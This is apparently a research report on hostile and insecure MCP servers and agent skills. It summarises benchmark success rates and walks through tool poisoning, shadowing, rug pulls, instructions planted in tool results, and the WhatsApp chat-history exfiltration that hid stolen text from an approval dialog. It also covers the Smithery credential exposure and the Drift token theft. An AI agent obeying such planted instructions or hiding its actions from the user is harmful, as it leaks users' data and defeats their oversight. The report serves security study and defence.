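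The team built a hostile server for each class and installed it locally. They tested the servers on three hosts: Claude Desktop, the code editor Cursor, and a simple host they built with the open-source framework fast-agent. The models were GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main test covered ten combinations of host and model, with 15 fresh conversations for each attack. An attempt counted as a success if the server achieved its intended effect without the host or the model stopping it.

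The examples below illustrate the classes, and the rates are averages across the combinations tested.

| Part of the server | Example of an attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Server name and description | Posing as PayPal's official server | 94% |
| Launch settings | Giving a container the whole disk | 100% |
| Startup code | Planting a backdoor at launch | 100% |
| Tool definition | Claiming that the tool must check every other tool's output | 89.3% |
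| Tool code | Sending the call's inputs to an outsider | 100% |
| Tool result | Passing a phishing link to the user | 100% |
| Resource description | Posing as a trusted data source | 66.7% |
| Resource code | Running harmful code when the host loads the resource | 100% |
| Resource content | Adding a false reassurance to a system log | 67.8% |
| Prompt description | Asking the user for unnecessary personal data | Not scored |
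| Prompt code | Running harmful code when the user selects the prompt | 100% |
| Prompt content | Adding an instruction to the user's request | 46.7% |

The four attacks through code worked every time, with every model. The servers were already installed, and none of the hosts checked whether a server's code matched its description. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at spotting misleading text, but protection against a server's code has to come from the host or the operating system.

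Attacks through tool results also succeeded every time. The hosts passed the results to the model without filtering them, and every model relayed the harmful content to the user.

The other text-based attacks depended much more on the combination of host and model. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attack through resource content succeeded in every trial on Claude Desktop but in only 13.3% of trials on fast-agent. Claude Desktop supplied the content as a text file, while fast-agent inserted it into the user's message, and further tests confirmed that this difference affected how models treated instructions in the content. Models also differed in a separate test of misleading resource descriptions, where GPT-4o and Gemini chose the malicious resource every time and o3 chose it in 13.3% of trials.

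The 46.7% figure for prompt content seems to be wrong. Cursor didn't support prompts, and the paper's results for the remaining six combinations average 61.1%. Success also varied by model. On fast-agent, the attack always worked with GPT-4o and o3 but never with Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini.

The host's standing instructions to the model can matter as much as the choice of model. The attack through a tool definition fooled GPT-4o in every trial on fast-agent and in none on Cursor. Using Cursor's instructions in fast-agent cut the attack's success rate there to 6.7%.

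## Can a server's text make the agent misuse its other tools?

Suppose the office manager from the invoice example connects a third server, a currency converter that runs on its provider's machines. The converter has no access to the manager's files, customer records or mail account. But the agent can reach the records and the mail through its other two servers, and the host puts the converter's tool definition in the same list as theirs. If that definition contains an instruction and the model follows it, the converter's provider can make the agent look up records and send emails.

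A hostile provider can try to make the agent misuse its other tools by putting instructions in a tool definition, writing a definition that changes how the model uses another server's tool, putting instructions in a result, or asking the host for output from the model.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. In the classic example, a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) had permission to write to a system folder that held its usage statistics and the billing records. A user with no right to change the billing records told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system allowed this because it checked only whether the compiler could write to the folder.

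An agent can be misused in the same way. The email server receives a valid call from the manager's host, with the manager's credentials, and can't determine whether the manager or the converter's provider caused it. A compiler can avoid the problem by checking the user's own permissions before it opens a file the user named. A host can't easily do the same, because the call doesn't show which part of the input led the model to write it.

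The software developer Simon Willison argues that language models are extremely vulnerable to confused deputy attacks because they trust any sufficiently convincing text. He also warns against combining private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. The manager's agent now has all three, because the accounting server supplies the data, the converter supplies the instructions, and the email server can send the data anywhere.

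### Instructions in a tool definition

The term tool poisoning comes from *MCP Security Notification*, a post published by the security company Invariant Labs on 1 April 2025. The company built a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's definition included a third input, a note, and contained instructions for the model to fill it with the contents of the host's MCP configuration file, which often holds credentials for other servers, and a private key file for logging in to other computers. It also contained an instruction to hide this from the user by explaining the mathematics of addition.

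The researchers connected the server to Cursor and asked its agent for a sum. The agent read both files and sent their contents to the server in the note. Cursor asked for approval first, but its dialog showed a shortened version of the call that left out the key.

This trick is most useful to a remote server, or to a local one in a properly restricted sandbox, because the agent fetches files that the server can't read itself.

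A poisoned definition can also take effect only when a trigger appears in the conversation. *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a definition that makes the model forward the whole conversation when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". An attacker could instead choose a trigger that appears only alongside valuable data, such as an access key or the name of an internal project. The server can't read the conversation directly, but the model can copy it into a tool call.

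Attackers have also tried tool poisoning outside the laboratory. For example, the Deadbugz server supplied poisoned tool definitions after three normal calls, though no victims are known.

### Definitions that redirect another server's tool

The adding tool could steal files only if the user asked for a sum. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and to a hostile server with a similar adding tool. The tool's definition contained a claim that, for technical reasons, all emails had to go to a certain address, with the real recipient named in the message. Cursor's agent sent every email to the attacker without needing to call the adding tool, even when the user had specified someone else.

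This technique is called shadowing. The office manager's currency converter could use it to divert invoices even if the agent never called the converter. A record of the agent's tool calls would show only the accounting and email servers, and the only visible sign of the attack would be an unfamiliar address in the call to `send_email`.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published six days later, combined shadowing with a rug pull:

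1. The user connects an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a second server that offers a fact of the day. The second server's definition is harmless, and the user approves it.
2. When the host starts the second server again, the server supplies a new definition. This one claims that WhatsApp messages must go through a proxy number and include the user's recent chats. The host doesn't tell the user about the change.
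3. The user asks the agent to send a message. The model calls the trusted WhatsApp tool with the attacker's number and adds the chats to the text.
4. Cursor asks the user to approve the call. The dialog shows a phone number and a short greeting. The chats come after a long run of spaces, so the user would have to scroll to the right to see them, and Cursor hides the scrollbar.
5. The user approves, and WhatsApp delivers the chats to the attacker.

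WhatsApp's encryption didn't stop the attack, because the message came from the user's own account. A sandbox around the second server wouldn't have stopped it either, since the server's code did nothing harmful. Invariant Labs described the loss as the user's entire chat history, but the attack took only messages that the agent had already retrieved in the conversation, so a user who had not asked about earlier chats would have lost much less.

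The two posts show that these attacks were possible in April 2025. They don't give a success rate, and the company had a commercial interest because it was promoting its security product for agents.

### Instructions in a tool result

A hostile server that puts its instructions in tool results has to wait until the agent calls one of its tools. Outsiders can also get instructions into tool results. In an update on 9 April, Invariant Labs removed the hostile server and sent the user a WhatsApp message containing an instruction. When the agent listed the user's chats, the trusted server returned the message with the others. The model followed the instruction and sent the user's contacts to the attacker.

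The wording that had worked in a tool's definition failed at first when it was placed in a message that the tool returned. The researchers had to make the message imitate the end of a record in the server's output, so that the instruction appeared to be outside the message. They suspected that models give tool results less weight than definitions. A hostile server would find this attack easier than an outsider who can only send a message, because the server writes the whole result.

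In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) took instructions that other researchers had written for tool results and put them in tool definitions. With the small model Qwen3-8b and its reasoning mode switched on, these instructions worked in 0.1% of cases, compared with 41.8% for instructions written for definitions. This is probably because a result is the newest text the model has read, while a definition is one of many that have been there from the start. An instruction in a definition therefore has to specify when it applies. A model's resistance to one kind of attack is thus a poor guide to its resistance to the other.

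### Requests for the model's output

The poem generator that wrote advertising copy at the user's expense used sampling, the MCP feature that lets a server request the model's output through the host. A hostile server can also write a sampling request that appears to the model to come from the user.

Maloyan and Namiot tested such attacks on an early version of MCP. The attacks succeeded in 58.3% of trials with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 71.4% with GPT-4o and 72.1% with Llama 3.1 70B. Depending on the model, the server obtained sensitive information in 42% to 61% of trials. The researchers also found that three hosts, Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue, did not visibly distinguish a server's request from the user's own.

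The danger depends largely on what the host gives the model along with the request. If the model sees only the server's text and has no tools, the server gains little more than free use of the model. If the model can also see the conversation or call tools, the server can request private data or actions in the user's name. All three models date from 2024, so the success rates may be very different for current models.

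### How often tool poisoning worked in tests

Three teams measured such attacks on larger sets of cases. Wang and colleagues used a language model to draft poisoned definitions for real servers and checked them manually. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated the writing and reused some of the same cases. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gave agents longer tasks and tested a wider range of attacks.

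| | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Zong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and tools | 45 servers with 353 tools | The same | Real servers in five fields, including finance and web search |
| Models | 16, in 20 settings | 9, in 12 settings | 13 |
| Attempts | 1,497 cases | 548 cases, one run each | 245 cases, three runs each |
| What counted as success | The model called a legitimate tool to carry out the planted action | The model called the legitimate tool the attacker had chosen | An automatic check found the attack's intended effect |
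| Success rate by model | 5.1% to 72.8% | 7.4% to 84.2% | 29.8% to 48.2% |

The settings outnumber the models because the first two teams tested some models both with reasoning on and with it off. The total of 1,497 cases comes from adding the three categories that Wang and colleagues list, although their abstract gives 1,348.

In each test, Wang and colleagues added one poisoned tool definition to a server's genuine ones, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the tool call it wrote. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. Attacks that changed an input to a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Attacks that disguised the definition as a background rule to trigger an unrelated action succeeded 26.7% of the time. A changed input is probably harder to notice because the model still calls the tool the user expects.

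The team counted an attack as failed if the model called the poisoned tool itself, even though a hostile provider would often welcome such a call. These calls made up 18.9% of the failures. In most of the other failures, the model carried out the user's request. Models rarely refused explicitly; Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%.

An attacker can also test and improve a definition before publishing it. Li and colleagues used one model to draft definitions, a second to judge whether they looked malicious and a third to test whether they worked. The drafting model then revised them for up to three rounds. For DeepSeek-V3, the success rate rose from 44.8% with the handwritten definitions to 78.4% with the generated ones, and for o1-mini it rose from 59.5% to 82.9%. It barely changed for DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

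The highest rate, 84.2%, was for GPT-3.5-turbo. Li and colleagues report a starting rate of 48.2% for that model, but Wang and colleagues had measured only 1.2% to 6.8% with the same category of attack, so the size of the improvement is doubtful. The two papers roughly agree on the starting rates for DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini, so those results are better evidence that automation helps attackers.

Zong and colleagues let each agent work for up to 20 rounds. In one case, the user asked about shares in Johnson & Johnson, and a poisoned tool definition made the agent look up Tesla instead. About three quarters of the cases involved attacks by servers, and the rest came through the host or the user, so the overall rates don't measure hostile servers alone. Definitions that redirected the model to a different tool worked 70.6% of the time, while other kinds of tool poisoning averaged 19.1%, so a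 different mix of attacks could easily have produced a much higher or lower overall rate.

An attacker also had more to exploit when more servers were connected. Maloyan and Namiot put one hostile server in each test setup, and attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when it was the only server and 78.3% when it was one of five.

Warning the model helped only a little. Zong and colleagues added a safety notice to users' requests, which lowered the overall attack success rate from 39.9% to 38.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The notice helped against some attacks, including credential theft, but attacks using lookalike tools succeeded more often. Maloyan and Namiot got a larger effect from a specific rule against passing data between servers without the user's confirmation. The rule cut the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 47.2%. Software outside the model can enforce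 such a rule more strictly, because enforcement then doesn't depend on the model following the rule.

### Do stronger models resist better?

In the 2025 benchmarks, stronger models were often easier to exploit. Attacks succeeded more often against all four sizes of Qwen3 that Wang and colleagues tested when reasoning was switched on. Across the 13 models in *MCP-SafetyBench*, those that completed more tasks tended to resist fewer attacks. Zong and colleagues suggest that developers had optimised the better models to follow tool instructions precisely, so the models also followed malicious ones. Thirteen models are too few to establish a general rule, but the results give no reason to expect capability alone to solve the problem.

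Anthropic's newer models resist prompt injection better than its older ones. The evidence comes mainly from system cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and safety tests. The security firm Gray Swan ran a general prompt injection test that gave attackers 15 attempts. The attackers' success rate fell from 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios.

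Results depend on where the agent works and what protects it. For Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attack attempts succeeded, or 2.09% with additional safeguards. Not every new model improved on every test. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported the best result up to then on a Gray Swan benchmark, but the model's scores on coding and computer-use safety fell between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published in November, reviews the system card of a model newer than Opus 5.

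OpenAI and Google have published less that allows comparison. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave scores on prompt injection benchmarks but didn't separate them by setting or show the effect of repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute success rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did better than Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 in an outside test from the same period, with attack rates as high as 92% for the rivals.

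Anthropic's progress suggests that a developer can make models more resistant as they become more capable. It is weaker evidence about tool poisoning, because tests such as the browser ones concern instructions hidden in web pages. A model that has learned to resist instructions in web pages may still treat a tool definition as part of its instructions from the host. The three MCP benchmarks tested tool definitions directly, but on models from 2025 or earlier.

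### Why a low success rate can still matter

A defence that stops 99% of attack attempts would probably fail against an attacker who can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one version of an attack will often resist similar ones. In Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder reports attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Although the actual rate for 100 attempts was much lower, it was still more than ten times the rate for one.

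A hostile tool provider can make many attempts without extra work, because hosts load its definition into one conversation after another. Suppose a poisoned definition works in one conversation in a thousand. The office manager might use the converter for months without harm, but if the provider's users start 10,000 conversations, the definition will succeed ten times on average. Failed attempts will probably give users little warning, because models in the MCPTox tests usually ignored a planted instruction without mentioning it.

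## How common are hostile and insecure providers?

Published figures for the share of dangerous MCP servers range from zero to about half, mainly because some cover hostile servers, some cover vulnerable ones, and some cover servers whose listings changed without notice. A server with a changed listing may be neither hostile nor vulnerable. Researchers have good data on changed listings, rougher data on vulnerabilities, and very little on hostile servers.

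### Flaws in the official registry

Anyone can publish a server in MCP's official registry. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) copied the whole registry in August 2026, when it held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 67,057 listings from six other registries in mid-2025.

Kraishan could fetch source code for 14,353 servers, about two thirds of the registry. Most of the rest had no usable repository link or linked to a repository that no longer existed. A scanner searched up to 40 files per project for 31 patterns that often indicate a flaw. It found at least one match in 15.2% of the scanned servers, and 11.1% had a match in a class Kraishan rated high severity.

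A match is only a suspicion. For example, a scanner can detect that a program builds a system command out of a piece of text, but it often can't determine whether an outsider could supply that text. Kraishan therefore checked 42 matches from each of seven classes by hand and corrected each class separately:

corrected share = (servers flagged ÷ servers scanned) × (real flaws ÷ matches checked)

For servers open to the network without authentication, this gives 1,373/14,353 × 30/42, or about 6.8%.

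| High-severity class | Servers flagged | Real flaws among 42 checked | Share before correction | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without authentication | 1,373 | 30 | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Passes a caller's credential on to another service | 98 | 33 | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| May run a caller's input as a command or code | 152 | 7 | 1.06% | 0.18% |
| Hidden instructions in a tool definition | 0 | None to check | 0% | None |

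The corrected shares add up to about 7.6%. Adding them is reasonable because only about 2% of servers had matches in more than one class.

Most of the 7.6% are servers whose code accepts connections from any computer on the network, accepts requests from any website, or switches authentication off. Kraishan blames the default settings in the templates and frameworks that developers build on. The danger depends on where the server runs, since far more people can reach a public cloud machine than a laptop behind a home router. Kraishan read the code but did not run any of the servers.

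Kraishan treats the corrected shares as lower bounds because the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the flaws that the scanner missed. The true shares could be much higher. Kraishan also checked 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two of them (1.7%) contained a real flaw. If those 120 were typical, the scanner missed flaws in about 4,000 of the 248,817 files it scanned. By comparison, it produced 4,719 matches in total, many of them false alarms. Two files are too few for a reliable estimate, and one person did all the checking.

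Scanners with different rules give very different rates. SecurityBrief reported that Island got at least one warning for 49% of the server builds Island examined. Island flagged 36% as priorities for review, not as confirmed vulnerabilities.

### Listings that change without notice

The registry held more than one version of 8,900 servers. Kraishan compared each version's description, packages and remote addresses with those of the next version. Of these servers, 51.1% had changed at least one of the three, and 40.6% had a silent change, in which the description or destination changed but every identifier stayed the same. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so the count excludes changes to them.

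In 370 cases (4.2%), the server moved to a different host but kept its name. A client that looks up the server by name would get the new address without a warning, although a client that has stored the old address would keep using it.

These changes are poor evidence of malice. Kraishan found rewritten descriptions on 36.4% of the servers, but counted any rewrite as a silent change, even one that only corrected a spelling mistake. Developers also change hosting companies for ordinary reasons, and Kraishan expects that most of the 370 moves were routine. But a takeover could look the same in the registry, which doesn't show who controls the old and new addresses.

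The timing of the changes also suggests ordinary maintenance. At least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared, when hardly anyone could have installed them. An attacker planning a rug pull has a reason to wait until users have approved the server. But the wait can be short, since `postmark-mcp` apparently became hostile two days after its first upload.

Servers with a silent change had almost three times the odds of a high-severity match. Kraishan suggests that careless development leads to both. Project size might also explain part of the link, since larger projects give the scanner more code to match and the comparison did not adjust for it.

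### Are popular servers safer?

GitHub stars are a weak guide to safety. Across all the scanned servers, Kraishan found practically no correlation between a server's stars and its number of matches. Among the most popular tenth of servers, 7.5% had high-severity matches, compared with 11.1% overall.

Stars are much less useful for choosing between real servers than they appear in a statistical model that holds size, age and a few other features constant. In that model, the odds of a match were about a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for an otherwise identical server with none. But popular servers also tend to be larger, and larger servers had more matches. Even with size, age, maintenance and licence included, the model explained very little of the difference between servers.

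Kraishan also found a peak of 18.6% in the second-lowest tenth of servers by popularity, and suggests that these servers are visible enough to attract users but not reviewers. That explanation seems wrong, because 7,156 servers in the registry data have no stars. The lowest few tenths probably consist entirely of such servers, and their order is arbitrary.

This evidence concerns only flaws in code. Stars may be an even worse guide to a provider's intentions, because an attacker can fake them, as MIOU's operators did.

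### Live tests in July 2026

In four rounds of searching in July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers running on the public internet and tested 414 of them. Padilla found 68 flaws to report to the servers' developers and checked them by hand. This count doesn't give the percentage of servers with flaws, because one server can have several.

One of the flaws was in a document-processing server that fetched any web address a caller supplied. Padilla gave it an internal address from which programs on Amazon's cloud can obtain credentials. The server responded in 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, which Padilla took as evidence that it could reach the address. Padilla retrieved no credentials. The developer then limited the tool to approved sites.

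Padilla found that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access to online services. Some of these servers used fixed tokens or keys instead, so not all of them were open to everyone. In the search on 21 July, 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) let callers use tools without any credential. The 91.8% is also a poor estimate for MCP servers in general, because Padilla left out servers that rejected all the initial requests, and servers that require a login are more likely to do that.

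Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that advertised the ability to run system commands and required no credential. An attacker who found a working one could take over the provider's machine and so compromise an honest provider. Padilla identified these tools from their names, descriptions and input formats, and sent only harmless test commands, so some may do less than they advertise.

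Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later. Many of these were probably experiments or temporary deployments. Only nine (22%) of the 41 servers that Padilla had rated critical were unreachable, so the most dangerous servers seem to stay online longer.

The 414 servers Padilla tested are a small part of the internet-facing population, equal to about 2% of the more than 21,000 MCP services that the internet-scanning company Censys had in its data by 6 May 2026 (*MCP Servers on the Internet*, 2026). Censys had counted 12,520 reachable services on 28 April, but some of the rise came from better coverage, since it had started looking only on 24 April. None of the tested servers were purely local, because nobody can test those from the internet.

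### Addresses that anyone could buy

OX Security examined where listed servers are hosted and found 5,095 different hostnames in 15,465 listings from five registries, one of its researchers wrote in The Hacker News. About 2.3% of the hostnames (about 117) no longer led to a server. Six used expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.

A buyer would take over the old server's traffic. However, the six hostnames are only about 0.1% of the total, and OX's article gives no estimate of how many agents still called them. The other dead hostnames may be on domains that someone still owns.

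OX also reported that 15.6% of the hostnames pointed to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. Location isn't a security flaw, but it can matter to a company with rules about where its data may go, and a European company might prefer a European server. Another 0.45% (about 23) used services that make a personal computer reachable from the internet, so those providers were probably running their servers at home.

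OX sells security products, and its article is a partner contribution that promotes its full report and a webinar, so it has a reason to make the ecosystem look lawless. Others can fairly easily check the count of expired domains, but calling MCP marketplaces a "jungle" is a matter of opinion.

OX's article also points out that studies like Kraishan's are limited because a remote server can run completely different code from what is in its public repository. A clean scan of the repository may therefore reveal nothing about the server an agent connects to.

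### Confirmed hostile servers

Most publicly known hostile MCP servers were found through separate investigations. Koi found `postmark-mcp`, Apiiro found MIOU's fake crypto tools, and Pillar Security traced the Deadbugz server. Korolevski (2025), in *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI*, reported three more from the main public registry of Python packages. All three contained the same code, which gave the attackers remote control of the user's machine, and together they had about 1,600 downloads. The README stated, in Chinese, that the server could run system commands and would connect to a fixed address when it started. Korolevski suspected that the attacker disclosed this to appear honest.

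Dividing these cases by the number of servers in the official registry would give a misleading rate, because the known cases come from npm, PyPI and GitHub, and investigators find only what they look for. They may never notice a server that attacks after a delay or targets only certain users.

Broad searches have found little evidence of malicious servers. The security firm Backslash Security found no obviously malicious servers but hundreds that were carelessly exposed to the network. Kraishan scanned 14,353 servers, found no overt tool poisoning, and put the upper limit on its prevalence at 0.027%, or about four servers. That limit is too low because the scanner could recover tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories and would miss instructions that an attacker had disguised. It also couldn't detect definitions that a remote server supplies only when it runs.

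Padilla's scanner, by contrast, flagged 47 of the 414 tested servers for tool poisoning. These were automatic flags, not confirmed attacks, and the category also included tool definitions that changed between two requests. Neither result gives a usable estimate of the share of servers that are hostile.

### What researchers found in skills

Researchers have measured malicious behavior more directly in skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a task. Like local MCP servers, skills can run code with the user's permissions, but researchers can download skills in bulk and test exactly what a user would get.

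Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. They searched for malicious ones in three steps:

1. A search for suspicious patterns, helped by a language model, flagged 4,287 skills.
2. The team ran each of these in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds, with fake keys as bait. Of the 4,287, 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address.
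3. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection.

One actor published 85 of the 157, each imitating a different brand. Without those 85, the share would have been about 0.07%, so a single attacker can double the share for a whole ecosystem. The registries later removed all 157.

The true share was probably higher. The team reviewed 413 of the skills it had flagged but not confirmed, and found that 1.9% were attacks its test had missed. At that rate, all 4,130 such skills would include about 80 missed attacks. Another 93.2% of the reviewed skills contained triggers that had not fired within 60 seconds. If a tenth of those were harmful, the number of malicious skills would more than triple.

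Rates also vary between marketplaces. The security firm Snyk counted 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on the marketplace ClawHub, according to *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026). That is 1.9%, about twelve times the rate that Liu and colleagues found elsewhere.

Guo and colleagues also gathered 703 malicious skills from ClawHub to study how they worked. Most (607, or 86.3%) delivered conventional malware by posing as useful skills that required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Only 12 (1.7%) targeted the agent's own goals, identity or instructions. One of these rewrote the agent's standing instructions so that the agent would serve the attacker's project and spread it to other agents.

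Two accounts had published 81% of the 703 skills. The share is this high partly because the team started with published incident reports and then looked for other skills by the same accounts. But Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own collection. Of their 157 malicious skills, 110 downloaded and ran outside code without trying to override the agent's instructions, while 16 tried to override the instructions without downloading and running outside code.

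Hostile MCP servers may follow the same pattern. MIOU's fake tools were also conventional malware, and reusing a working password stealer is easier than writing instructions that reliably fool many different models. A deployer who worries only about prompt injection could therefore overlook conventional malware, which may be more common.

Flaws are also much more common than confirmed malice in skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a scan of 42,447 skills in which 26.1% had at least one vulnerability. It also describes a malicious campaign that stole login keys and cloud credentials and reached more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026. Some of the affected machines were automated build systems, so the campaign probably affected fewer people than that. A very small share of malicious packages can still do great damage if enough machines install them.

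### What nobody has measured

No study has measured what share of MCP servers are hostile. Liu and colleagues studied skills but excluded MCP servers. In a comparable study of MCP servers, researchers could run local servers in isolation and watch what they do. With remote servers, they would see only the replies, not what the provider does with the data it receives.

No one has measured how often users connect to a hostile server. The census gives a server with no stars the same weight as one with thousands of users, so the 7.6% figure is not the chance that the office manager's email package has a serious flaw. It is even less useful for estimating the chance that the package's author is stealing mail. These counts also exclude private servers inside companies.

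It is also unknown how often attackers take over honest providers. Researchers could start with the 370 servers that changed hosts, a manageable number, by asking each developer whether the move was intentional and checking who controls the new address.

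## How does one compromised provider reach many organisations?

Takeovers of honest providers may be rare, but a single one can reach thousands of machines. In a cascade, one compromise spreads to other tools, agents or organisations through the trust between them. Attackers can start a cascade by breaking into a platform that runs servers for many providers, stealing the access tokens that one provider keeps for its customers, or putting malicious code into a package that many providers use. The victims may not have been careless, and some have never heard of the company where the attack began.

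### Smithery: one credential for 3,243 applications

The accounting company in the invoice example runs its own remote server. Smaller providers often use a hosting platform instead. Smithery, one of the registries that accepted Song and colleagues' test server, also offers hosting. A developer submits a GitHub project, and Smithery packages the code in a container and runs it.

In June 2025, researchers at the security firm GitGuardian found that a developer could use this process to attack the platform:

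1. Each project includes a settings file that names the folder Smithery should build from. Smithery's software accepted any folder on the build machine, including folders outside the project.
2. The researchers submitted a test server whose settings pointed to the home folder of the account that ran the builds. Developers also write the build instructions, and the researchers' instructions sent them a list of the files in that folder. A second build sent them the contents of one file.
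3. The file held a credential for Fly.io, the cloud company on whose machines Smithery ran the servers. Smithery's build system used the credential to store finished containers.
4. Fly.io has one type of credential for storing containers and for controlling machines, and this one carried the rights to do both. It opened 3,243 applications. Most were MCP servers, and some were parts of Smithery's own service.
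5. The researchers ran a harmless command on one machine with full administrator rights. They then recorded the traffic reaching one server and found a client's key for the Brave search service in a request.

An attacker could have repeated the last step on the other servers. GitGuardian estimates that this would have exposed thousands of customers' keys to hundreds of services. The estimate extrapolates from one server's traffic, but the same credential worked on all the servers. Most MCP servers rely on fixed, long-lasting keys, which a thief can use until the owner replaces them. An attacker in control of the servers could also have rewritten their tool definitions and results, which would then have reached the model of every connected agent.

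GitGuardian noticed the path error on 10 June and reported it to Smithery on 13 June, with a full demonstration. Smithery replaced the credential the next day and completed its fix on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but its timeline starts with the discovery, so it doesn't show how long the flaw had existed.

The providers whose servers ran on Smithery had no part in the mistake. The weakness was in a build system that neither they nor deployers could inspect, so a deployer could have read all of a server's code, found nothing wrong, and still lost a key.

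### Ten providers on one platform

Suppose ten providers run their servers separately, each with a 0.5% chance per year of being compromised. Now suppose all ten move to one hosting platform, which has the same 0.5% chance per year, and that they can then be compromised only through the platform.

| | Ten independent providers | Ten providers on one platform |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one compromise in a year | 1 − 0.995<sup>10</sup> ≈ 4.9% | 0.5% |
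| Chance of all ten in a year | 0.005<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.5% |
| Expected number compromised in a year | 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 | 0.005 × 10 = 0.05 |

The expected number of compromised providers is the same whether they are independent or share a platform. Ten independent providers would have a small incident about every 20 years, while a shared platform would have one that compromises all ten about every 200 years. With 3,000 providers, the expected number would be 15 a year either way. Independent providers would produce about 15 compromises almost every year, while the platform would usually produce none and occasionally 3,000.

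Which arrangement is better depends on whose risk is considered. A deployer that uses only one of the ten providers faces a 0.5% chance of compromise either way. If a deployer uses all ten, and one hostile server is enough to steal its data, the shared platform is safer because it lowers the chance of compromise from 4.9% to 0.5%. The shared platform is worse for anyone who has to deal with many victims at once, such as an insurer or a national security agency, and for a deployer that hoped to switch from a compromised provider to one of the other nine.

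The example understates the risk of using a platform, because a platform can protect the machines but a provider can still write harmful code or lose control of its GitHub account. If each provider kept its own 0.5% risk and the platform added another 0.5%, the expected number of compromised providers would double to about 0.1, and the chance of at least one compromise would rise to 5.4%.

The platform's own risk may also differ from 0.5%. GitGuardian argues that a concentration of servers makes a valuable target, and an attacker who can take over 3,000 servers with one flaw has reason to look harder for it. At a 2% yearly chance, the expected number in the original example would quadruple to 0.2. But a platform can pay for security staff that a lone developer can't afford, and at a 0.1% chance the expected number would fall to 0.01. Smithery's case supports both arguments, since the platform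 had a serious flaw and fixed it within two days of the report.

### Salesloft Drift: stolen tokens

Two months after the discovery at Smithery, an attacker exploited a similar concentration of credentials at Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift much as a deployer connects a remote MCP server, although Drift was not one itself. Many had linked it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Each of these companies gave Drift an access token for its Salesforce account, and Drift stored the tokens so that it could work unattended.

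Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) described the attack for Google in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. The attacker used stolen tokens to enter the Salesforce accounts of numerous companies from 8 August 2025 or earlier until at least 18 August. The attacker first counted the customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in an account, then exported large volumes of data. The attacker then deleted the export jobs, but this did not remove the logs.

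The attacker then searched the exported data for more credentials, including passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud, and tokens for the data-storage company Snowflake. Google's team concluded that collecting credentials was the operation's main purpose. Support cases can contain them because people asking for help sometimes paste in a password or a key. A token stolen from Drift could therefore give an attacker access to a customer's Salesforce records, and credentials in those records could give access to the customer's cloud account or to the accounts of the customer's own clients. Larsen and colleagues observed the search for credentials but did not report that the attacker had used any it found.

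On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not linked Drift to Salesforce were safe, but on 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email feature and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

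Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though some may have lost nothing valuable. That is still a remarkable number for a single break-in. The attacker didn't need to find a flaw in Salesforce's core platform or deceive any customer's employees, because the tokens were genuine and customers had granted them on purpose.

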